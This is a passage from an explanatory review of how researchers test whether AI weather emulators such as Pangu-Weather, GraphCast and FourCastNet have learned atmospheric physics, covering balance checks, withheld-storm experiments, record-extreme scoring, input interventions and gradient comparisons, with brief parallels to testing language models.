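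Pangu-Weather's winds also departed too little from geostrophic balance. Real winds constantly depart from it a little, and these departures make air converge and rise, which produces much of the rain. Over a few days in September 2023, the model's vertical motions were about 40 percent weaker than in ECMWF forecasts of the same nominal resolution. Bonavita reasons that such motions are harder to predict, so a network trained to minimise error suppresses them. Blurring is only part of the explanation, because Pangu-Weather was smoother than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in the first day but less smooth at large scales by day five. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) also found weak vertical motions and small departures from geostrophic balance in Pangu-Weather's forecasts of one typhoon.

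Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, tested Pangu-Weather and Aurora on storms in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific from 2020 to 2025. There were roughly 200 storms, all from outside the models' training periods, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. Both models reproduced the storms' tracks, speeds and outer sizes well. But their storms satisfied gradient wind balance less often than those in ERA5, especially near the centre, and the ring of strongest winds was too wide. Averaging could explain some of these errors.

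Noise can also break a balance. Bris, an emulator from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, uses a stretched grid, with points 2.5 kilometres apart over northern Europe and about 31 kilometres apart elsewhere. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with MEPS, a numerical model with the same fine grid, for Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre 17 kilometres from its position in the analysis, compared with 14 for MEPS, and its average wind error was smaller than that of MEPS. But its strongest wind was too weak, at 23.5 metres per second compared with 26.4 in the analysis.

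Bris's wind and pressure disagreed far more than those of MEPS, and the disagreement grew with lead time. Conservation of mass also requires air flowing together at one level to match the vertical motion above and below it. In Bris this relation held roughly for the storm as a whole but disappeared at small scales. The main cause was faint noise from one grid point to the next. Such noise matters because, in the formula for $v_g$, an error of just ten centimetres in the height difference between two points 2.5 kilometres apart on a pressure surface changes the balanced wind by more than three metres per second. On a 28-kilometre grid, the same error changes it by 0.3. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged each point with its surroundings over about 32 kilometres, the noise vanished and the balance largely returned. Bris had therefore learned the large-scale relation, but the noise made its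 raw output useless for calculating that relation.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) combines several such checks in one framework and applies it to a year of ten-day forecasts. Effective resolution is the wavelength below which a forecast retains less than half of ERA5's wind energy. Excess imbalance is the forecast's typical departure from geostrophic balance minus ERA5's, so zero is ideal.

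| Model | Effective resolution, 12 hours | Effective resolution, 10 days | Excess imbalance, 10 days | Drift in atmospheric water per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (numerical) | 112 km | 112 km | 0.2 m/s | −0.10% |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 315 km | 315 km | −0.5 m/s | +0.02% |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | 1.8 m/s | −0.27% |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | 2.1 m/s | +0.18% |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | 28.8 m/s | no humidity data |

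GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts got blurrier. FuXi, a Chinese emulator, also gained false energy at the smallest scales, and its winds ended up largely unrelated to its pressure field. GraphCast added water to the atmosphere, while Pangu-Weather removed it. NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow, did well throughout, but its good score for conserving dry air means little because Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's surface pressure in the calculation.

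A physical balance can also be too easy to satisfy. A forecast of no wind and equal pressure everywhere would be in perfect geostrophic balance, just as the random Connect-4 program gets perfect compression. The emulators came closer than ERA5 to hydrostatic balance, which relates the temperature of a layer of air to its thickness, probably because they had smoothed away real disturbances. A balance test is informative only when combined with checks of accuracy and energy.

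### Which broken rules matter?

Numerical models break rules as well. HRES lost water at more than a third of Pangu-Weather's rate, and ERA5's budgets of mass and energy don't quite balance. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán and, after smoothing away noise in several emulators, could not conclude that the emulators balanced wind and pressure worse than numerical models did. Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, compared four emulators across all tropical ocean basins. The emulators' storms had warm cores and inflowing air, as real storms do, and their different fields were consistent with each other, but their winds were too weak.

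Developers have reduced some of these faults by changing how they train the models. Pasquini and colleagues report that a newer version of Bris has finer detail because its loss also compares the energy at different scales. Generative models are less prone to blurring, although GenCast's samples have the noise problem described earlier. WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI ensemble trained partly on a database of past storms, now predicts the tracks, intensity and size of tropical cyclones about a day or more further ahead than leading operational models, according to Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. This is strong evidence that learning from data does not inherently make forecast storms too weak, though a model that predicts intensity well could still produce unbalanced winds.

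As with the noise in GenCast's ensemble, how much a fault matters depends on the use. Emulators can predict a typhoon's track well despite unrealistic inner winds, but an engineer estimating storm surge needs those winds to be right. A water drift of 0.27 percent a day is tolerable for a week, but would remove more than half of the atmosphere's moisture in a year if it continued at that rate. For researchers studying how storms develop, the most serious fault is the absence of departures from balance, because those departures drive the development. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that Bris can't serve that purpose.

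These faults are weak evidence that emulators have not learned the dynamics at all. The loss function causes blurring, and grid noise can hide a relation that the network has learned. FuXi's growing imbalance is harder to explain this way, because neither averaging nor a little noise is likely to produce a typical error of 29 metres per second.

Games and street maps provide tests for language models that are at least as clear as a violated balance, since a move is either legal or not. Such tests can also give partial credit. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) has a model write out a chess position and scores it by how many of the move sequences that are legal from the true position are also legal from the model's version. A misplaced pawn that hardly affects play therefore lowers the score less than a missing queen.

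Ordinary prose has no comparable set of known rules. One could adapt the compression test by describing the same situation in two ways and checking whether a model gives the same answers about it. But the model's continuations may reasonably differ, because wording also conveys tone and emphasis, and a detective story may mislead on purpose. Incoherence in prose also has no natural unit like metres per second, and there is no equivalent of ERA5 to show how much is normal. People contradict themselves too, so a fair test would have to compare a model's contradictions with those in human writing on the same subject.

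## What happens on cases unlike the training data?

The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed. Suppose someone who doesn't know this measures the force only at speeds from 5 to 10 metres per second, and draws a straight line through the measurements at 5 and 10. In units where the force at speed $v$ is $v^2$, the line is $15v - 50$. At 7 metres per second it gives 55, and the true value is 49. At 40 metres per second, which is hurricane strength, it gives 550, and the true value is 1,600. More measurements between 5 and 10 would show only small errors in the line, but one measurement at 40 would show a large error.

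An out-of-distribution test runs a network on cases that differ in a stated way from its training data. If the network fails, the rule it learned doesn't extend to those cases, though it may still work well on cases like the training data. If the network succeeds, it has probably learned something more general, provided the cases really were new to it.

No day's weather over the whole globe closely matches an earlier day's, so every forecast is trivially for a new case. A test is more useful if it states how the case is new. A storm may be stronger than any in the archive. It may be new only to the place it hits, and *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) warns that a local record need not be unprecedented for a model trained on the whole world. Or it may combine familiar conditions in a new way, such as wind and humidity values that a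 city has had separately but never together.

### Training without strong cyclones

Meteorologists use "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can check a forecast of a storm that never happened. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) therefore made artificial gray swans by deleting real storms from the training data. The study used FourCastNet, an Nvidia emulator that takes relatively little compute to train, and prepared five versions of its ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

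| Training set | States removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, and those just before them |
| Random | An equal number, chosen at random from states without strong cyclones |
| No western Pacific | Those with such low pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Those with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

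A threshold of 988 hectopascals roughly separates Categories 1 and 2 from the major cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The second and third sets were both a quarter smaller than the full one, so comparing them shows the effect of losing strong storms apart from that of having less data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set. Each network took about a week to train on four processors. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

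Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the pattern. According to a plain-language account by Sun and colleagues, its winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour in a day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hectopascals. The networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast the rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached pressures below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none reached a pressure below 980 hectopascals in five days.

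Across all 20 storms, these networks had some skill for the first day if the storm was weak at the start. Once the real storm's pressure reached 988 hPa, the predicted storms almost stopped deepening. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed that threshold, the networks weakened it toward the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the network was becoming unstable.

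The usual scores did not reveal this. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on the surrounding winds.

Every training set still included pressures below 988 hectopascals, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and were not removed. But heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while storms at higher latitudes draw mainly on the contrast between warm and cold air, and their low pressure is less closely tied to strong wind. The networks evidently couldn't transfer what they had learned from those storms to tropical cyclones.

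FourCastNet could transfer what it learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that every western Pacific test storm would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hectopascals. They forecast 3 of the 13 storms there about as well as the networks trained on the full data. In the North Atlantic experiment, the forecasts were also much better than those from networks trained without any strong cyclones. FourCastNet had apparently learned a rule for strong cyclones that works in more than one ocean, although its inputs reveal where a storm is and it could in principle have learned a separate rule for each ocean. It could not learn the shared rule from weak cyclones alone.

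Blurring can't explain the failure, because all 25 networks had the same loss function. A lack of physical balance doesn't explain it either, because within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, wind and pressure were about equally out of balance in the networks trained with and without strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that forcing a network to respect this balance would be enough to fix the failure.

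However, the networks may have learned something false because of the deletions. Suppose ten storms in the archive have a pressure of 990 hectopascals, and six hours later five have deepened to 984 while five have not changed. Deleting every state that leads below 988 leaves only the five that did not change. A network that learned perfectly from these would predict that storms at 990 never deepen. This could explain part of the slowdown near the threshold. It is a weaker explanation for the forecasts that began beyond the threshold, where the networks had no tropical examples.

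FourCastNet is also only one emulator, and an early one. Sun and colleagues expect others to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but they are explicit that this is only an expectation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, but on a different task. Its generative model, StormGen, produced many rainstorms in a range of duration and intensity that the researchers had withheld from training. StormGen had to produce plausible storms, whereas FourCastNet had to forecast that a particular storm would become extreme. A model might produce plausible storms by extrapolating slightly from familiar ones, without representing what makes a real storm intensify.

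A network trained on strong cyclones can still lose what it learns from them. In *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026) saved an emulator at every stage of its training and tested each version on cyclones. For some storms, the network learned something about intensity and later lost it. These storms tended to be in unusually moist surroundings, so the network may have unlearned the relation between moisture and intensity. This can happen because cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global simulations, so a change to the parameters that slightly improves predictions for the other 99.5 percent can lower the average loss while making cyclone predictions worse.

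### How GraphCast forecast Dubai's flood

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the most in the emulators' training data for that area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, estimate that that much rain falls there about once in 150 years. GraphCast and ECMWF's emulator AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 eight days ahead.

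The storm was new to Dubai mainly because it combined a strong south wind with high humidity. Each had reached that level there before, but never at the same time, and together they carried a record amount of moisture north.

A network could have got this right by extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai, or by learning from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which the study calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north. To test whether GraphCast depended on them, the researchers altered the data so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area had more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own record unchanged and trained GraphCast a little further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for the flood fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressures well, and its average scores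 on 72 other dates hardly changed.

So rainfall data from other places affects what GraphCast predicts for Dubai, as one would expect if it uses much the same rule in Dubai as elsewhere. The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because it capped rainfall instead of deleting storms. The altered data still contained powerful storms, but with falsely low rainfall, and GraphCast may have learned that false relation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clear demonstration would require training GraphCast from scratch without those storms, which they considered too expensive.

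They also looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms outside the tropics from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. Its trouble with heavy rain therefore begins at amounts well within the range of its training data, at least partly because its forecasts are blurred. Blurring can have a large effect. FuXi predicted only about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead, but 44 one day ahead, when its forecasts are sharper.

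The flood was outside GraphCast's training data in location, because Dubai had never had such rain, but it came from a fairly ordinary kind of storm in an unusual place. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast's internal activations may be similar for storms with similar dynamics, wherever they occur. If so, the Dubai forecast would have been interpolation between familiar cases. That would not make it less impressive, since the laws of motion are the same in Dubai and Florida, and a network that had learned them should treat the two places alike.

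### Who forecasts records better?

Single storms are poor evidence for general claims. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record. They defined records separately for each grid point and calendar month, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records worldwide.

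On these cases, ECMWF's physics-based HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The emulators predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the temperatures would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecast for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that emulators have a structural problem with extrapolation.

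Their critics reply that a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees and each day's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42. A forecast of the average, 39, is three degrees too low on every day that breaks the record and three degrees too high on every other day. Someone who looks only at the record days will find a large bias in a forecast that has none overall. A forecast that is always 42 will look perfect on those days, despite raising a false alarm half the time. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid it by also selecting the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

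Zhongwei Zhang, who led that study, then helped examine how far its result depends on the scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three emulators for 2022, using the same starting states and reference data for all of them. The following figures combine lead times from one to ten days.

| Records and model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that didn't occur | Forecast records per observed record |
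|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat, GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat, Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind, HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind, GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind, Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES catches more records than the emulators but also raises more false alarms. It does better when only the days with records are counted. The emulators do better at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave should not use that score to choose its forecasts.

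Another approach is to measure how much information a forecast contains, whatever its bias. An emulator that predicted 37 degrees before every 42-degree day, and never otherwise, would be five degrees too low each time, but anyone who knew this could correct the forecast. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, an earlier study, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method and scored the probabilities. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. These scores show potential skill, because the researchers fitted the conversion to the same weather they tested it on. The later comparison, which used the operational starting states as the reference, was closer, and HRES did best on records at short lead times.

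Generative models avoid the problem with averages. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* compares two of them, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ENS ensemble on heat records in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every ENS member predicted, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. The AI ensembles were also better overall when the study counted false alarms.

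These figures use ECMWF's operational starting states as the truth. The results against ERA5 were mixed. The two references often differ on which events were records. One contains 795,818 record cases for 2022 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ENS.

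*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, raising the threshold step by step beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage over ENS in heat grew from 18–34 percent at the record itself to 55–62 percent at the highest threshold. This is weaker evidence of good extrapolation than it appears, because only 28 cases in the year were that hot and ENS had predicted more than eight times as many. Much of the advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. For wind, most of the AI ensembles lost their advantage at high thresholds and long lead times, and a small version of GenCast was worse than ENS throughout.

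They also repeated part of the original comparison with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For heat and cold records in 2020, all three models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references.

Generative models also forecast winds that are too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than ENS for about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. Cyclones are too weak in ERA5 itself, and further training on ECMWF's operational data had not removed the bias. Adding a database of past storms to the training data may correct this, since WeatherNext Cyclones predicts intensity well.

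For record heat, the best AI ensembles now beat the physics-based ensemble of 2022, and the station data make it hard to attribute this to a favourable choice of reference. Emulators that give a single forecast predict too few records, largely because they are trained to predict an average. The evidence on extreme wind is less favourable to AI.

These comparisons test extrapolation less strictly than deleting the strong cyclones does. A record for Madrid in May may be an ordinary temperature for Madrid in July or Seville in May, and the training data contain both. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* therefore leaves open whether emulators have trouble beyond their training data, but it shows that their forecasts of record heat are so far no worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

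### New problems for language models

Researchers know which years of ERA5 an emulator trained on. They seldom know what a leading chatbot trained on, because its developer doesn't publish the text. Even the developer would struggle to find every passage that resembles a given question. If a chatbot solves a puzzle, its training data may have included a close copy from a forum. Companies also train chatbots on large numbers of specially made problems, which outsiders never see.

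Small networks trained from scratch avoid this difficulty because their training data is known. The taxi networks that failed after a few detours and the chess networks that made more illegal moves after a random opening were therefore failing on unfamiliar cases. But these failures are weak evidence about systems many thousands of times larger.

Researchers can test a large language model by altering a familiar problem and seeing whether its score falls. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names in planning problems, GPT-4's performance collapsed. If the altered problem is no harder than the original, a lower score shows that the model relied on something the alteration removed. Keeping the difficulty the same can be hard. For example, replacing 12 with 4,867 in a word problem leaves the reasoning unchanged but makes the arithmetic harder. A steady score is also limited evidence, because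 the altered problem may belong to a type that appears thousands of times in the training data.

Researchers can also write new problems and keep them private. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take an expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these had looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions. A model that had memorised the official solutions would have repeated those errors. The methods GPT-6 Astra needed were presumably in its training data, much as heavy rain elsewhere was in GraphCast's.

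*ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to pose problems whose solution methods are also unfamiliar. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At launch, people could solve all of the environments, while leading AI models scored under 1 percent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

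The November scores show that language models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, at least in environments of this kind, so the March scores did not prove that they can't. The scores don't show why the models improved. The newer models may be better at exploring in general, their developers may have trained them on many similar games, or both. Scores also depend heavily on the setup, since the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored very differently in two setups.

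Controlled removal of training data can identify a cause. Researchers trained two groups of FourCastNet networks in the same way, with the same design and amount of data, but removed data at random for one group and removed strong cyclones for the other. Only the second group failed on Category 5 storms, so the missing storms had to be the reason. Including strong storms from another ocean restored much of the skill, which showed that the networks could partly apply what they learned in one ocean to another. A benchmark score, however hard the test, is more difficult to explain because the models being compared differ in many aspects of their training. A low score may come from missing data, a poor test setup or an inability to generalise, and a high score may come from learning a general rule or from training on similar cases.

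Researchers could run the same experiment on language by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes a certain subject. This would be extremely expensive for the largest models but affordable for small ones. Removing the subject from the text would be harder. Sea-level pressure alone is enough to identify every strong cyclone in ERA5, but no comparable measure identifies every text that bears on chess. A model trained without chess books would still learn some of the game from novels, obituaries and newspaper columns.

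## What happens when the input is changed on purpose?

An input intervention changes what goes into a trained network but not the network itself, whereas removing strong cyclones from the training data changes what a network can learn. Researchers can use input interventions to test a network on weather that no archive contains, such as a hurricane in completely dry air, and compare its output with what physics predicts.

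They can change three things. Suppose the atmosphere's rule is

$$x(t + \Delta t) = F(x(t), u(t); \lambda)$$

where $x$ is the state of the atmosphere, $u$ stands for outside influences such as sea temperature and carbon dioxide, and $\lambda$ for fixed numbers such as the strength of gravity and the speed of the Earth's rotation. Moving a storm changes $x$, warming the ocean changes $u$, and making the planet spin twice as fast changes $\lambda$.

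Training on past weather prepares an emulator much better for some of these changes than for others. The state of the atmosphere changes every day, and separately in each region, so ERA5 contains plenty of evidence about how a change of state affects what follows. Outside influences have varied much less since 1979, and some of them rose together. Gravity and the Earth's rotation have not varied at all, so training does not penalize a network that represents their effects wrongly. Emulators usually have no input for gravity or rotation anyway, whereas a modeller can edit their values in a numerical model.

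### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam ran their four textbook experiments from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in ERA5. Pangu-Weather would normally start to change this average by itself, so they subtracted that change at every step:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f$$

Here $N$ is Pangu-Weather, $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere and $f$ is a steady push, which was zero in three of the experiments. If $x(t)$ equals $\bar{x}$ and $f$ is zero, the result is $\bar{x}$ again, so any change that follows an added disturbance is a response to it.

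When researchers added a disturbance to Pangu-Weather's input, the response began near the disturbance and spread outward in all four experiments. They had expected the model to do badly. A real disturbance spreads at a limited speed, but nothing in the training stops a network from changing the weather in Chile as soon as someone edits the weather near Japan.

| Change | Response expected from physics | Pangu-Weather's response |
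|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics around Indonesia | Winds converge along the equator, with a rotating wind pattern on either side, and waves travel toward the poles | Both, with the waves growing until day 20 |
| A trough, or dip in the upper-level pressure pattern, east of Japan in winter | A surface storm forms east of the trough, and the disturbance spreads downstream | Both, with small secondary storms typical of that ocean; much weaker storms in summer |
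| A 100-metre dip in the height of one pressure surface, with no wind to match | Air moves toward the low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it blows around the low | Inward wind after one hour, nearly balanced wind after six |
| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and the air is moist | It grew if it started more than about 5 hectopascals deep, and decayed in air without water vapour |

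The third experiment is the hardest to explain by remembered weather, because large dips in pressure outside the tropics practically always come with wind. The wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise as it strengthened. The timing is also plausible, since the Earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn the swing of a pendulum by a quarter circle at this latitude. Hakim and Masanam used Pangu-Weather's separate networks for steps of one, three and six hours, and the results still fit together as one sequence. The networks agreed less well on the equator, where the response jumped whenever a different network took over.

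The heating experiment changed the state of the atmosphere, though it looks like a change to an outside influence. Pangu-Weather has no input for heating, so Hakim and Masanam added a little warmth to its output after every step. The network only had to respond correctly to slightly warmer air, whatever the cause.

They compared the results with earlier research and did not run the same experiments in a numerical model, so they tested the patterns and timing of the responses more than their exact sizes. They also built the trough and the hurricane seed from statistical relations in ERA5, which made both resemble weather in the training data. Pangu-Weather may not represent the heat that condensing water releases, even if it has learned that storms decay in dry air. Still, a network that had learned no dynamics would be very unlikely to produce four such different responses. Other emulators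 have done less well. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Indiana University, ran similar tests on several of them, and most produced at least one physically unrealistic feature.

### Many small changes at once

Editing the input one place at a time is slow. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in each input number on a single feature $K$ of the forecast. It is the equivalent of the Jacobian for that one feature. Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks because training already uses the same kind of calculation. Numerical models need a separate program called an adjoint, which is difficult to write.

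Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared gradients from an emulator and a physics-based model for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in 2010. The forecast quantity $K$ was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The emulator was Nvidia's SFNO, and the physics-based gradients came from an earlier study with a US Navy model, COAMPS. In both models, the storm's strength depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, west of Portugal. The gradients for temperature and wind also had very similar shapes, though SFNO's were coarser. Changing the starting state in the direction of SFNO's gradients strengthened the predicted storm, and the opposite change weakened it by about as much.

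Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but memorising the storm would not have helped much, because ERA5 contains no version of it with a drier filament. The agreement is therefore good evidence that SFNO learned something about how moisture feeds such a storm.

This evidence is also limited. The two models had different starting data, variables and grids, so Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison purely qualitative. It covers only one storm and one feature of the forecast. Gradients describe only small changes, so agreement near the weather of February 2010 is not evidence about an ocean four degrees warmer. SFNO's forecast also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this.

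Accurate forecasts don't guarantee accurate gradients. Suppose the true rule is $y = x^2$ and a network has learned $y = x^2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, found a milder version of this in four networks they trained on a simulated fluid, heated from below and cooled from above. They compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of the same simulation, so differences in grid or starting data could not affect the results. All four networks forecast well. On a scale where 1 means two patterns of gradients match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the network with the best forecasts scored about 0.8. The second-best network scored about 0.3, no better than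 the one with the worst forecasts. When the researchers changed the starting state, the second-best network's responses were the least accurate of the four.

Researchers also use gradients to search for a starting state that leads to a chosen outcome. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study that intensified the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest and another that shifted Hurricane Fiona's track toward that of Superstorm Sandy. Such a search favours the changes that have the largest effect in the network, so it may well exploit false sensitivities like SFNO's. Running the edited state in a numerical model would be a sensible check.

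### Correcting one variable

In 1969 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues asked whether a history of temperatures alone was enough to work out the wind. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so temperature determines the thickness of each layer of the atmosphere. The thickness of the layers determines the slope of the pressure surfaces, and away from the equator that slope largely determines the wind.

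Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tried this on four emulators. Each ran freely for 30 days from 1 February 2023, by which time its weather was unrelated to the real weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers overwrote its temperatures every six hours with those from a reanalysis and left the other variables alone. In a second experiment, they overwrote the wind instead. If an emulator has learned how the variables depend on each other, the uncorrected variables should also move toward their true values.

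| Emulator | Temperature corrected: fall in west–east wind error near the equator | Wind corrected: fall in temperature error | Average over all pairs of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 71% | 52% |
| Aurora | 52% | 69% | 46% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 55% | 43% |
| GraphCast | −9% | 28% | 21% |

The first column is for a latitude of 2 degrees north and a height of about five kilometres; the second combines all latitudes and heights. The minus sign means GraphCast's wind got worse. At 40 and 60 degrees north, correcting the temperature reduced GraphCast's wind error by about 15 percent. When the researchers overwrote GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 levels, its wind near the South Pole reached 1,895 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. They prevented this by leaving the top 11 levels unchanged, and the table shows those results.

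Aurora's improvement near the equator is notable because the simple balance between pressure and wind does not hold there. Charney's group found that temperature could determine the wind even at the equator, but a later study with a more detailed model found that this required unrealistically accurate temperatures. Diggikar and colleagues regard Aurora and Prithvi WxC as support for the Charney group's result, but they ran each experiment only once, from one starting date. An emulator's average climate can also drift when it runs freely for a month, and correct temperatures may reduce the wind error partly by undoing that drift rather than by recovering that day's weather.

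GraphCast probably failed more because of this unusual procedure than because it hadn't learned how temperature and wind are related. It was trained on rollouts of at most three days, and here it received abrupt corrections after 30 days. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) tested similar relations in a setting closer to GraphCast's training, using it for data assimilation. There, an ensemble of short forecasts shows, for example, how much the wind tends to differ when the temperature nearby differs, and the system uses these relations to correct the wind after a temperature measurement. During a month of regular corrections from real observations, GraphCast's ensemble had about the same spread and relations between variables as one from a physics-based model. The system with GraphCast did as well as the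 fully physics-based one or better, except near the top of the model.

### Turning the planet around

One kind of intervention can be checked without a numerical model. If someone rotates the whole planet's weather, land, sea and sunlight by 180 degrees of longitude, the correct forecast is the original forecast rotated by 180 degrees, because the laws of physics are the same at every longitude. *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models* (Höver, Klöwer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test and two mirror tests, one swapping north and south and the other swapping east and west. Both purely data-driven models and hybrids with built-in equations failed, producing unphysical results.

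The hybrids' failure is more surprising. The project page *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time* had proposed a similar test and explained why NeuralGCM might pass. NeuralGCM's network corrects one column of air at a time and has no information about where the column is, so in principle it could apply what it learned from winter in Spain to summer in Britain.

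Höver and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned relations specific to each place instead of general principles. But an emulator could have learned the principles and still fail. GraphCast, for example, receives no sea temperatures, so to forecast well it must have learned that the water off Peru is cold. On a rotated planet it would apply that fact to the wrong ocean, even if its fluid dynamics were perfect. Swapping east and west is an even harsher test because it effectively changes the physical rules. The mirrored storms turn the wrong way for their hemisphere unless the planet also spins backward.

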